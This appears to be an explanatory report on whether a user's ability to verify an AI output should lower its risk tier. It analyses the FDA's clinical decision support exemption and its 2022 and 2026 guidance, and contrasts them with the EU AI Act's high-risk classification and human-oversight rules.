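# Should the user's ability to verify an output set an AI system's risk tier?

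## What does it mean for a user to be able to verify an output?

Laws on artificial intelligence often sort systems into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny a system gets before and after its release. Under some of these laws, a system gets less scrutiny if its user can check what it produces. Whether that is a good rule depends on what "can check" means, and that varies a good deal even between two programs the same hospital might buy.

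One program warns a doctor that two drugs on a prescription interact, and links to the official label of one of them. The doctor can find the relevant sentence in the label and check the warning against it within a minute. Another program writes a long report on how to treat one patient's cancer, and links to the several dozen clinical studies it used. To find out whether the report's conclusion is right, the doctor would have to read the studies, judge how well the researchers ran them, notice any that the program left out, and decide whether the people in them resemble this patient, which could take days. Both programs show their sources, but a busy doctor has time to check only the drug warning.

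### What a higher tier costs

The usual argument for risk tiers is that they keep obligations proportionate. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) that tiers match a developer's obligations to the system's risks and capabilities. One respondent to its consultation proposed a "baseline plus" scheme, in which every system meets a common minimum and riskier systems meet further requirements. Tiers can be based on capability, so that a very powerful model ranks high however people use it, or on use, so that software for medicine or hiring ranks above software for sorting photographs. Rules about users checking outputs mostly appear in tiers based on use.

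A higher risk tier costs a developer more money. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* schedule lists the fees for October 2026 to September 2027. A developer pays $28,653 for review of a 510(k), the application for a product much like one already on sale. A De Novo request, for a new kind of product with low or moderate risk, costs $191,020. Premarket approval, the route for the riskiest class, costs $636,732. Small businesses pay a quarter of these sums. Developers also pay $13,785 a year for registration and, in the riskiest class, another $22,286 a year for periodic reporting. On top of these fees, they pay for the tests and clinical studies that go into the application. Developers don't owe the fees for software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

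The European Union's higher tier is the "high-risk" class of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), says this class requires risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and an entry in an EU database. Developers must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that documenting a system and providing information about it will cost about €8,000 per system. Across all providers, it gives a maximum of €100–500 million a year for compliance and around €100 million for verification, and about a third more if technical standards are not ready in time. These are forecasts, since nobody has yet had to pay for the duties in full. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties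 start in December 2027 for systems with listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A relation between an output, a user and a situation

Verifiability is the extent to which a given user, with the time and knowledge they have, can find out whether an output is correct without relying on the system that made it. It depends on the user and their circumstances as well as the output. For example, a pharmacist with time to check can verify a warning about taking two drugs together, but may not be able to during an emergency. A patient who has never heard of either drug may not be able to verify it at all.

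Because the user must be able to verify the output "without relying on the system," asking a chatbot whether it is sure does not count. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that this kind of self-checking cannot catch errors that a model makes consistently.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether an answer is correct, and illustrates it with an AI system that has to say whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If the system answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. But if the drawn path runs through a wall, the person learns only that this path fails, and another may exist.

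Then they change the task to finding the nearest of three exits. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit now barely helps, because the person still has to find the best routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to all three would help. The cancer report resembles this harder maze because it recommends one treatment over others, and good evidence for that treatment does not show that it is better than the alternatives. The report is also a synthesised output, meaning one that combines many sources or steps into conclusions that no single source states, so the doctor has no one sentence to look up.

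Checking an output takes time, skill and access, and can take far more resources than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of writing false articles with language models to the cost of fact-checking them with an AI agent. For the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check, a ratio above 100. Machines did both tasks, so the ratio can't be applied to human checkers such as doctors, but the reason for the gap probably can. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), generation produces plausible output, while a checker has to establish that it is reliable, and every new reader has to repeat that work. Machine-checkable outputs, such as formal proofs, are among the easiest to verify because a program can confirm that they are correct against a stated specification.

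### Four conditions

To verify an output in practice, a user needs access to its basis, the competence to judge that basis, time to do so before acting, and a reason to make the effort. Fok and Weld cite similar conditions from earlier work in group psychology by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, on when a group will recognise one member's right answer. The group needs a shared language and enough information, the other members need enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Much of the work in a human group therefore falls on the member with the answer, whereas with software most of it falls on the reader.

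The basis of a recommendation is the sources, the patient or case facts, and the reasoning it supposedly rests on. Users can lack access to this basis for ordinary reasons. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) describes a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies but withholds the full study reports and does not show which studies best match the patient. The FDA thinks a doctor cannot independently review such a list.

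The competence needed to verify an output depends on the task. Someone checking an AI reading of a prostate scan has to know where the prostate lies in the image. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) expect doctors with long experience of a disease to be better at noticing when a system misdiagnoses it. This is plausible, and it means that a consultant can be able to verify the output of a program when a new graduate cannot. A user with both access and competence may still lack the time to verify an output. The FDA does not accept that professionals can independently review software meant for critical, urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have time.

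Users also need a reason to check, and this is the condition people most easily forget. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one respondent wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The complaint is fair, because people buy these tools to save the effort that checking takes. A good track record weakens that reason further. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that a long run without trouble can breed what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Even making people answerable can backfire, since someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats motivation partly as a problem of job design, on the view that people who find the work meaningful are more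 likely to do it properly.

All of these conditions must be met, because strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. A regulator can learn from the product file whether the sources are available, who the intended user is and how urgent the use is, but can learn whether users will take the trouble to check only once the product is in use. Ideally, the regulator would know the detection rate, which is the share of a system's errors that the user notices before acting on them. This rate differs from verifiability because users may not catch every error they are able to catch.

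### Explanation, review, checking and authority

Rules about human involvement tend not to distinguish between seeing an explanation of a result, reviewing the basis for it, checking it and having the authority to overrule it. A user may be able to do some of these but not others.

An explanation of how a system reached its output may be accurate without helping the user verify that output. In an example from Fok and Weld, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The system highlights the phrases that influenced it, all of which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights may accurately show how the system worked, but a user who read only them would accept the wrong answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, however, a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography lets the user verify the answer.

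Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks from the literature up to 2023, most of them using the classifiers of that period. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. This pattern would be stronger evidence if someone other than the theory's proponents had sorted the studies, without knowing the results.

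Reviewing the basis of a recommendation means examining the sources, facts and reasoning behind it. United States device law has a test called independent review, which requires that a professional be able to examine this basis and so need not rely primarily on the recommendation. But a review can fail to show whether the recommendation is correct. A doctor might read every study in the cancer report, find each one sound, and still accept a wrong conclusion because the program missed a large trial that found the opposite. A doctor might also reject a correct conclusion because the argument given for it was poor.

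Checking a result means finding out, by any method, whether it is correct. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists the ordinary methods: comparing the output with outside sources, asking an expert, and following up the references. Some of these methods need no explanation from the system.

Knowing that an output is wrong is different from having the authority to change it. Article 14 of the AI Act lists the ability to interpret a system's output separately from the ability to disregard, override or reverse it. Sterz and colleagues likewise distinguish "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) from "causal power" (being able to change what happens), and warn of "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing. A junior clerk may see that a benefits decision is wrong but be unable to change it, while the manager who could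 reverse it may not know that it is wrong. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that somebody must answer for the use of even a correct output, because perfect self-checking would still not settle who accepts responsibility.

### Facts, reasoning and outcomes

What a user checks matters as much as whether they check. With the drug warning, the doctor checks one fact, whether the label lists the interaction. The cancer report contains hundreds of such facts, and a reader with patience could confirm them one at a time. Its reasoning is harder to check, because the reader must judge whether the program gave a small trial too much weight and whether results in younger patients apply to an older one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* makes the general point that a reader can do some parts of verification by skimming, while others require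 working through the argument's internal logic.

Outcomes are even harder to verify, because they come after the decision and depend partly on luck. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants who are identical on paper and get the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have checked either prediction against the outcome beforehand. Similarly, in much of medicine, a doctor who has verified every fact in a report and followed its reasoning still cannot verify that the treatment will work. A law that refers only to "verifying the output" does not specify which kind of verification it means.

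### The question for a law on tiers

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards such as human checking, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. Suppose a share *p* of a system's outputs is wrong and acting on a wrong one does harm *s* on average. The inherent risk per output is then *p* × *s*. If users notice a share *d* of the errors, and have the authority to act on what they notice, the residual risk is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *s*.

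The share of errors that users catch, *d*, can change as a system improves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system did not flag, and it grows as systems become more reliable. For example, suppose a system makes two errors per 100 outputs and users catch half of them, leaving one uncaught error. If the system improves to one error per 100 outputs, but users relax and catch only one error in ten, 0.9 uncaught errors remain. Halving the system's error rate has reduced uncaught errors by only 10%, so patients are hardly safer. Attached sources also do little to help users catch errors of omission, since a doctor cannot look up the source of a warning that never appeared. For some work, *d* may be close to zero however hard people try. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem by developing methods for supervising AI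 systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided.

A legislator can treat verifiability in three ways. The first is to let it lower the tier, as in the United States, where some medical decision-support software escapes device regulation if a professional can independently review its recommendations. The second is to make it a duty within a tier, so that the developer of a high-risk system must make checking possible but doesn't get a lower tier for doing so. The third is to ignore it when setting the tier, which then depends on purpose and severity, and leave the checking to users and their employers. The European Commission rejects the first option in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider cannot call a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted on the legal site LexBlog. The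 American and European approaches differ over whether a regulator may lower its estimate of the risk to account for the user's checking before it sets the tier. A regulator that does this has to assume some value for *d*, usually before anyone has measured it.

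## How does the United States exemption for medical software use independent review?

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. It added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA its power over devices. Four of the kinds are software for hospital administration, healthy living, keeping patient records, and storing and displaying test results. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is software that advises health professionals on the care of individual patients. It is the only kind whose exemption requires that the user be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

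### The four criteria

The FDA divides section 520(o)(1)(E) into four criteria. The developer must intend the software to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
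3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when they decide.

Software that meets all four criteria is not regulated as a medical device at all, rather than being placed in a low risk tier, so its developer needs no FDA clearance or approval and owes none of the fees described earlier. The exemption applies separately to each function of a product. If a hospital program both warns about drug interactions and analyses heart traces, the FDA regulates only the analysis of the traces, although under the U.S. Code the agency may consider how the warnings affect that analysis.

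Criterion 1 has little to do with whether a user can check the output. Software that marks nodules on a scan is always a device, even though a radiologist can check the marks by looking at the scan, which is far easier than checking a report that draws on several dozen studies. Software that judges from a smartphone photograph whether a mole is malignant is also always a device, as FDA staff explained in a 2022 webinar. Under the same criterion, software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but a stream of readings from a wearable glucose monitor counts as a "pattern" and makes the software a device. Verifiability is therefore necessary for this exemption but not sufficient.

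The U.S. Code also lets the FDA bring exempt decision-support software back under device rules if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, the FDA must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also weigh how likely and severe the harm would be, how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgement, who will use it and where, and whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's output. The FDA also keeps its authority over any software that meets the statutory criteria for the riskiest class of device.

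### How the FDA's reading changed

The statute has not changed since 2016, but the FDA has interpreted it in several ways. The agency's guidance is not binding, but developers follow it closely because it shows when the FDA is likely to treat their software as a device.

The FDA's first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), required that the professional be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The sources behind the recommendation had to be public, easy to access and understandable to that professional. This came close to requiring that the user be able to check the result as well as review the argument for it.

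A second draft, in 2019, kept much of this idea. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the test was whether a professional could independently confirm the output from the same inputs and basis, however complex or secret the algorithm. But the FDA combined this test with a measure of the stakes. It borrowed a grid from an international forum of device regulators, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019) reproduces that grid. The grid rates software by whether the patient's condition is critical, serious or non-serious, and by whether the software treats or diagnoses, drives a decision, or only informs it. Ratings run from I, for software that informs the care of a non-serious condition, to IV, for software that diagnoses a critical one.

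MobiHealthNews' *FDA releases revised draft guidance CDS software final guidelines device* gives two examples of how this would have worked. A program that flags patients with signs of opioid addiction without explaining exactly how would have been regulated, partly because the FDA classed the situation as critical. A program that picks over-the-counter allergy drugs without an explanation would not have been regulated, because the condition is not serious. The FDA was willing to accept an output that nobody could verify if it could do little harm.

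The final guidance of September 2022 dropped both the grid and this leniency. The FDA had received 67 sets of comments. Staff said at the FDA webinar that some people wanted more leniency, others wanted less, and others could not tell how the grid applied. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concluded that the new reading significantly narrowed the exemption. Software now failed Criterion 3 if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it supported an urgent decision. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* objected that the statute contained no such conditions.

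The FDA's 2022 guidance also weakened the test of independent review, though this change drew less attention. The guidance no longer required that the professional be able to reach the same recommendation alone. It also no longer required sources to be public, and accepted information that the developer had given to the user. It still required that the user be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

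The FDA revised the guidance again on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The revision removed most of the language on urgent decisions from Criterion 3 but left a stray reference. The law firm Polsinelli pointed this out two days later in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A version dated 29 January deleted the reference and replaced the earlier version on the FDA website.

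### What a developer should disclose

The FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by disclosing several kinds of information, though it accepts other approaches that also enable independent review. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the cancer report in the previous section, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks the approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer. The FDA regards the program as exempt if the developer does the following.

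The developer first states what the program is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The use must not be urgent, and the FDA expects these professionals to have the time and training to assess the studies.

The next item is a list of the inputs that explains in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. In this example, the inputs are the cancer diagnosis and the patient's demographic details. The list can help a doctor notice that something is missing, such as kidney function, and consider it separately.

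The developer then describes the method and the data in plain language. The method might be a pooled analysis of trials, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. The description of the data should let the professional judge whether the data came from people like their own patients, and whether the developer tested the program on data not used to build it. For the chemotherapy program, the developer also explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including its size and whether it was randomised.

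The developer also reports the results of any clinical studies that validated the program. Professionals should be able to see how well the program performs and for which groups its performance is untested or uneven. The guidance sets no minimum standard for these results.

Finally, the output should give the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result. It should also show how the program applied its logic to the patient. The chemotherapy program identifies the studies that match the patient most closely, gives the basis for its ranking, and includes the warnings from each drug's label.

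Most of this information describes the product in general, and the developer may put it in the labelling, which a doctor might read once or never. Only the patient-specific information has to come with each output, and it helps a doctor the most in catching an error in a particular case.

The FDA also describes a program that does not qualify for the exemption. It suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the intended professionals have enough time and training. But the developer does not adequately disclose which information the program takes from the patient's record. It also omits whether the development and test data were independent, how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, and which variables most influenced a recommendation. The program is therefore a device,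 although nothing in the example suggests that its advice is bad.

The depression program in the previous section does nearly the same job as the chemotherapy program, but it is a device because it discloses too little about its studies. Its developer could take it out of regulation by disclosing more, without improving its recommendations. This gives developers a useful incentive to be open, but it also means that the less accurate of two programs can get the exemption if its developer explains it better.

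In 2026 the FDA added a warning against information overload to its guidance, which says developers should put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. They may also describe the "general approach" behind a recommendation, whereas the 2022 guidance asked for a summary of the "logic or methods". The warning is sensible, since a doctor with ten minutes won't read forty trial reports. But the developer or the program chooses what goes first, so a doctor who reads only that part is relying on that choice and may never see a trial that contradicts the recommendation.

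### Why urgent uses fail

The FDA excludes urgent uses under Criterion 4 because the user lacks time for review and because urgency increases automation bias, as the user cannot properly consider other information. Its examples of urgent uses include alarms for stroke and sepsis. A program that sends patients with long-standing back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon can be exempt from regulation, but one that does the same for back pain after an accident cannot.

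Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That is weak evidence for a claim about how doctors behave. But the simpler point about time does not depend on that paper, because a doctor who must act in five minutes cannot read the studies first.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as urgent. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke University asked the FDA whether a developer could avoid the problem by having its program predict events far enough ahead that a professional has time to read the relevant literature and reach their own decision. FDA staff replied that there was no single cut-off because it depends on the condition, the place in the health system and other factors. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision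 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the new guidance also leaves the term undefined.

Sendak's question contains a good definition, under which a decision would be time-critical if it had to be made before the user could finish checking the output. The threshold would then depend on how long checking takes. The FDA instead looks mainly at how urgent the medical situation is. In another of its examples, a program applies a scoring rule to a radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's brain scan to indicate whether to start a drug. The FDA classifies the program as a device partly because the decision is urgent. If the rule is short, though, a doctor might be able to apply it by hand in less than a minute.

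### Why tools for patients fall outside

Software that advises patients or their carers can't qualify, however well it explains its advice, because the statute refers only to a "health care professional". The FDA defines this term broadly as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses, social workers, respiratory therapists and technologists as well as doctors.

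The law uses a professional qualification as a stand-in for competence. This is convenient for a regulator, which cannot examine every user, but it fits some cases badly. A patient who has lived with diabetes for thirty years may be better at spotting bad advice about it than a newly qualified technologist. But most patients cannot judge a clinical trial, and a developer selling to the public cannot know which patients are able to.

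In a 2017 draft, the FDA proposed not to enforce device rules against patient software comparable to the exempt software for professionals. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support* (2019) reports that the second draft limited this to software that informs the care of non-serious conditions and lets patients evaluate the basis for its output themselves. The 2022 guidance dropped the proposal, and Covington notes that the 2026 revision did not restore it. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce device rules against some patient software, including software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments.

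### One recommendation instead of a list

The biggest change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that professionals shown one answer, rather than a list of options, are more likely to accept it without considering other information. It therefore held that software that gives a single diagnosis, a treatment plan for a specific patient or a risk score failed Criterion 3.

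Covington points out that this seemed to require developers to list several options in every case, even when only one treatment was clinically appropriate. Adding inappropriate options to the list would not help anyone verify the recommendation.

The 2026 guidance offers "enforcement discretion" in such cases, meaning that the software still legally counts as a device but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. This applies when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, including independent review. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the result for developers is much the same as an exemption, except that the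 FDA can withdraw its leniency.

The FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor would need to check that claim too. The difficulty is the same as in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, where seeing a good route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest. A doctor who receives a list can at least ask why the program ranked one drug above another, but a doctor who receives a single drug has to think of the alternatives unprompted. The FDA has removed its 2022 warning about single answers from the guidance without citing evidence that the warning was wrong.

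The difference between an answer and a recommendation is sometimes only phrasing. In 2022, FDA staff described a program that identifies a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and confirmed biopsy. They said it was a device because its output was a specific treatment. The 2026 guidance adds the example of a program that uses the same kinds of information to tell the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. This program meets the first three criteria and is exempt if it also allows independent review. The newer example does differ in tying the output to the drug's label, which a doctor can look up. But a developer could probably turn the first program into the second by rewriting a sentence and adding a link.

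### Three versions of a heart-risk tool

The FDA uses a heart-risk tool to show the limits of its leniency. The basic version predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a peptide that the heart releases under strain. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff named the criterion that each version fails. They assumed that the basic version has only one clinically appropriate output.

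| Version of the tool | Criterion that the FDA says it fails | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | 3: it gives a specific output | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4: the professional lacks time to review the basis | A device under FDA oversight |
| Also uses genomic data of unproven relevance | 1 and 2: it uses data that the exemption does not cover | A device under FDA oversight |

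Only the 24-hour version fails because the doctor lacks time to verify its output. It can use the same inputs as the basic tool, and its developer can publish the same explanation. But a doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act without first looking up the research, as they could when discussing long-term risk at a routine appointment. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify how far ahead a tool must predict to qualify for its leniency, so a developer whose tool predicts events in the next week or month cannot tell whether it qualifies.

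The genomic version fails to qualify for the exemption because of its data. It would still be a device even if its developer disclosed every genetic variant it considers and stated that nobody has established their relevance. This could also be seen as a verifiability problem, since a doctor has no accepted body of knowledge against which to judge such an input. But under the FDA's scheme, a developer can't make up for using such data by explaining it more fully.

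The heart-risk tool also helps to show that the 2026 changes differ in how much they affect checking. The FDA redefined "pattern" and "medical information", which affects the data that exempt software may use but has little to do with checking. It also moved urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, which tied it to the user's ability to review the basis for a recommendation, but Covington finds that the FDA's overall approach to urgent uses is unchanged. The new advice on disclosure and information overload directly affects what a user can verify. The leniency towards single answers formally concerns Criterion 3, but it may affect checking more than any other change because it changes what the doctor sees.

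### Intention and actual use

The statutory test concerns what the developer intends. Criterion 4 covers software "intended" to enable review, so that "it is not the intent" that professionals rely primarily on its recommendations. This is normal in device law, where intended purpose largely determines whether a product is a device. It also means that a product's status can be decided before anyone uses it. But a developer can sincerely intend doctors to review every recommendation, and supply everything they need to do so, while the doctors accept each one at a glance.

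The FDA addresses the four conditions for verification set out earlier to different degrees. It deals with access by asking for disclosure, with time by excluding urgent decisions, and with competence by asking the developer to name the intended user, whom its examples assume to have suitable training. It says much less about whether users have a reason to check. The closest it comes is saying that it considers a program's level of automation when it applies Criterion 4, but it doesn't explain how much automation is too much.

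The FDA does not usually ask for evidence of what users do. It says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, a sentence that also appeared in the 2022 guidance, and it does not specify which cases or what result would pass. Neither version of the guidance calls for developers to estimate the detection rate, which they could do by planting errors among a program's recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch.

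Developers decide for themselves whether their products meet the exemption's criteria. Those who are unsure can email the FDA or ask it for a formal determination, but those who are confident can start selling without contacting the agency. The FDA may then have no file on the program and no easy way to learn whether doctors review its recommendations. The agency can bring exempt software back under device rules, and when it does, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the recommendations. That is closer to a test of real conditions, but the FDA would first need to find out about the problem.

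### The dispute over the 2026 revision

Critics of the 2022 guidance thought it required too much. Gonzalez and Newberger write that its disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", and that developers could not tell how to explain an output adequately without revealing proprietary information. National Law Review reports similar doubts about whether developers of sophisticated AI tools could supply details of their algorithms, data and validation. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who feared that developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid regulation. These critics largely welcomed the option to disclose less.

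Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA sign-off before the policy was relaxed could now reach clinics without it. They argue that outputs need to be more than explainable and traceable, and that researchers must also find out how much information to give doctors, when, and in what form. For example, a long list of possible diagnoses might prompt needless tests, while a short one might leave out the right answer. Goodman and Morgan think the technology could improve access to care, and they mainly call for safety research and for companies to share the data it needs.

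Both complaints can be right, because a rule can demand more documentation than developers can reasonably produce and still fail to show whether doctors catch errors. But the lawyers' objection is weaker as an argument for widening the exemption. If a developer cannot explain the basis of a recommendation, the statute treats the software as a device, which the developer can still apply to sell. The objection is stronger where the FDA asked for details that no doctor would use, such as a technical account of an algorithm that would not help anyone judge a particular recommendation.

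The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has, to some extent, put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. Their concern is about accuracy, which reviewing the basis for an output may not reveal.

The revision's practical effect is still uncertain. Cooley does not consider it a "sea change", and Covington points out that the guidance never directly addresses AI, which leaves open whether a language model can meet Criterion 4 at all. Goodman and Morgan's prediction is most plausible for tools that offer a single diagnosis, since these benefit most from the new leniency. Goodman and Morgan give the example of AI scribes, which take notes during an appointment and may soon suggest diagnoses and treatments based on the conversation. A doctor who doesn't remember the conversation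 closely may be able to look up the guideline behind a suggestion, but not confirm that the patient described the symptoms it is based on.

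## How do other laws treat a human check?

Under the Cures Act, a professional's ability to review the basis of a recommendation can exempt software from device regulation. The European Union's AI Act does not ease a developer's obligations on that basis. Laws on automated decisions about loans, jobs and public benefits fall in between, and some depend on what the human reviewer does in practice.

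### Classification by purpose in the AI Act

A system can enter the AI Act's high-risk class in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already need an independent assessment under EU product law. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses within each area count. For example, software that scores a person's creditworthiness is listed, but software that scores only companies is not.

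The European Commission explained how to apply the list in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. According to paragraph 70, classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A human reviewer cannot change that purpose and so has "no effect on the classification". For example, software that scores job applicants is intended to evaluate them, whether the recruiter studies each score or accepts it without checking. This is the reason for the rule quoted earlier, from paragraph 71, that providers (the Act's term for developers) cannot get a system classified as low-risk by adding a human check.

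The EU AI Act applies the human check after classification. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override outputs, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, at least two such people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The system remains high-risk even though two separate checks should catch more errors than one.

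The Commission does consider human override earlier, when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III. Article 7 requires it to weigh how autonomously such systems act and whether a person can override them. The possibility of checking can therefore keep a whole category of systems off the list, but a provider cannot use it to take a single product off.

A good argument for this approach is that a provider must classify its system before selling it, when nobody has used it or knows how often reviewers will catch its errors. The deployer also decides how many cases a reviewer must get through in a day. The drawback is that a hiring tool that shows the CV line behind each point it awards is in the same tier as one that gives only a score, although Article 14 may require the second tool's provider to show more.

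### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class, despite its listed use, if the system does one of four kinds of minor work. The Commission calls this the filter. The rationale is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Meeting one condition is enough, without a separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous. The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They do not apply to products that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

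One exemption is for narrow procedural tasks, such as converting scans into text, sorting documents into categories or spotting duplicates. The draft guidelines describe a tool that does all of this with visa applications and puts each document into a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". That tool can be exempt, but not if it also labels documents as more or less useful, hides some of them or comments on the applicant's credibility. The Commission considers these extra functions part of judging the application, which indexing leaves to the officer.

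American device law draws no such line. The FDA exempts a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs because a doctor can review the basis for the ranking. A test of verifiability might reverse the Commission's treatment of the visa tools. An officer with a ten-page file can read all of it and check whether the top-ranked documents deserve their place, but may never notice that the indexing tool filed a letter about an earlier refusal under "translations". The Commission's distinction depends on how far a tool steers the decision, not on how likely the officer is to catch its errors. That is defensible, since the misfiled letter is still in the file and nothing directs the officer to ignore it, but an exempt tool can still cause a mistake that nobody sees.

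Another exemption covers tools that improve the result of work a person has already completed. In this case, the software checks the person's work. It may polish a text, flag contradictions in a finished decision or link the decision's conclusions to the evidence. It may not propose a substantially different solution, and its improvements should not change anyone's rights or economic position. The draft does not make clear what happens if an official reverses a decision because of a flagged contradiction, although the purpose of flagging is surely to allow such corrections.

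The rules are looser for a tool that looks for patterns in past decisions. The standard example is software that spots anomalies in how a teacher grades. The tool may only compare finished grades with earlier ones, without proposing new grades. If the comparison leads someone to change a grade, "proper human review" must come first. The Commission defines this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the tool's result together with everything that went into the original assessment. It adds that the tool should flag each discrepancy and give information about it. This is the closest the filter comes to a test of verifiability, since the reviewer needs both the output and its basis. But the provider only has to show that it does not intend the tool to change assessments without such a review.

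The last exemption is for preparatory tasks, such as searching or linking files before an assessment starts. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify, because it supplies general information and does not analyse the applicant's case. It would not qualify if it made a specific recommendation on the case. The American exemption is almost the opposite, because it exists for software that makes recommendations about individual patients.

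### Where human involvement still counts

Under paragraph 71, human involvement can count in classification only as evidence of what the system's task is. Suppose a benefits officer decides a case and writes up the reasons, and software then checks the text for contradictions. The officer's completed decision helps to show that the software only improves finished work. If the software instead scores the applicant first and the officer then approves or rejects the score, the officer's involvement doesn't show this, however carefully the officer checks the score.

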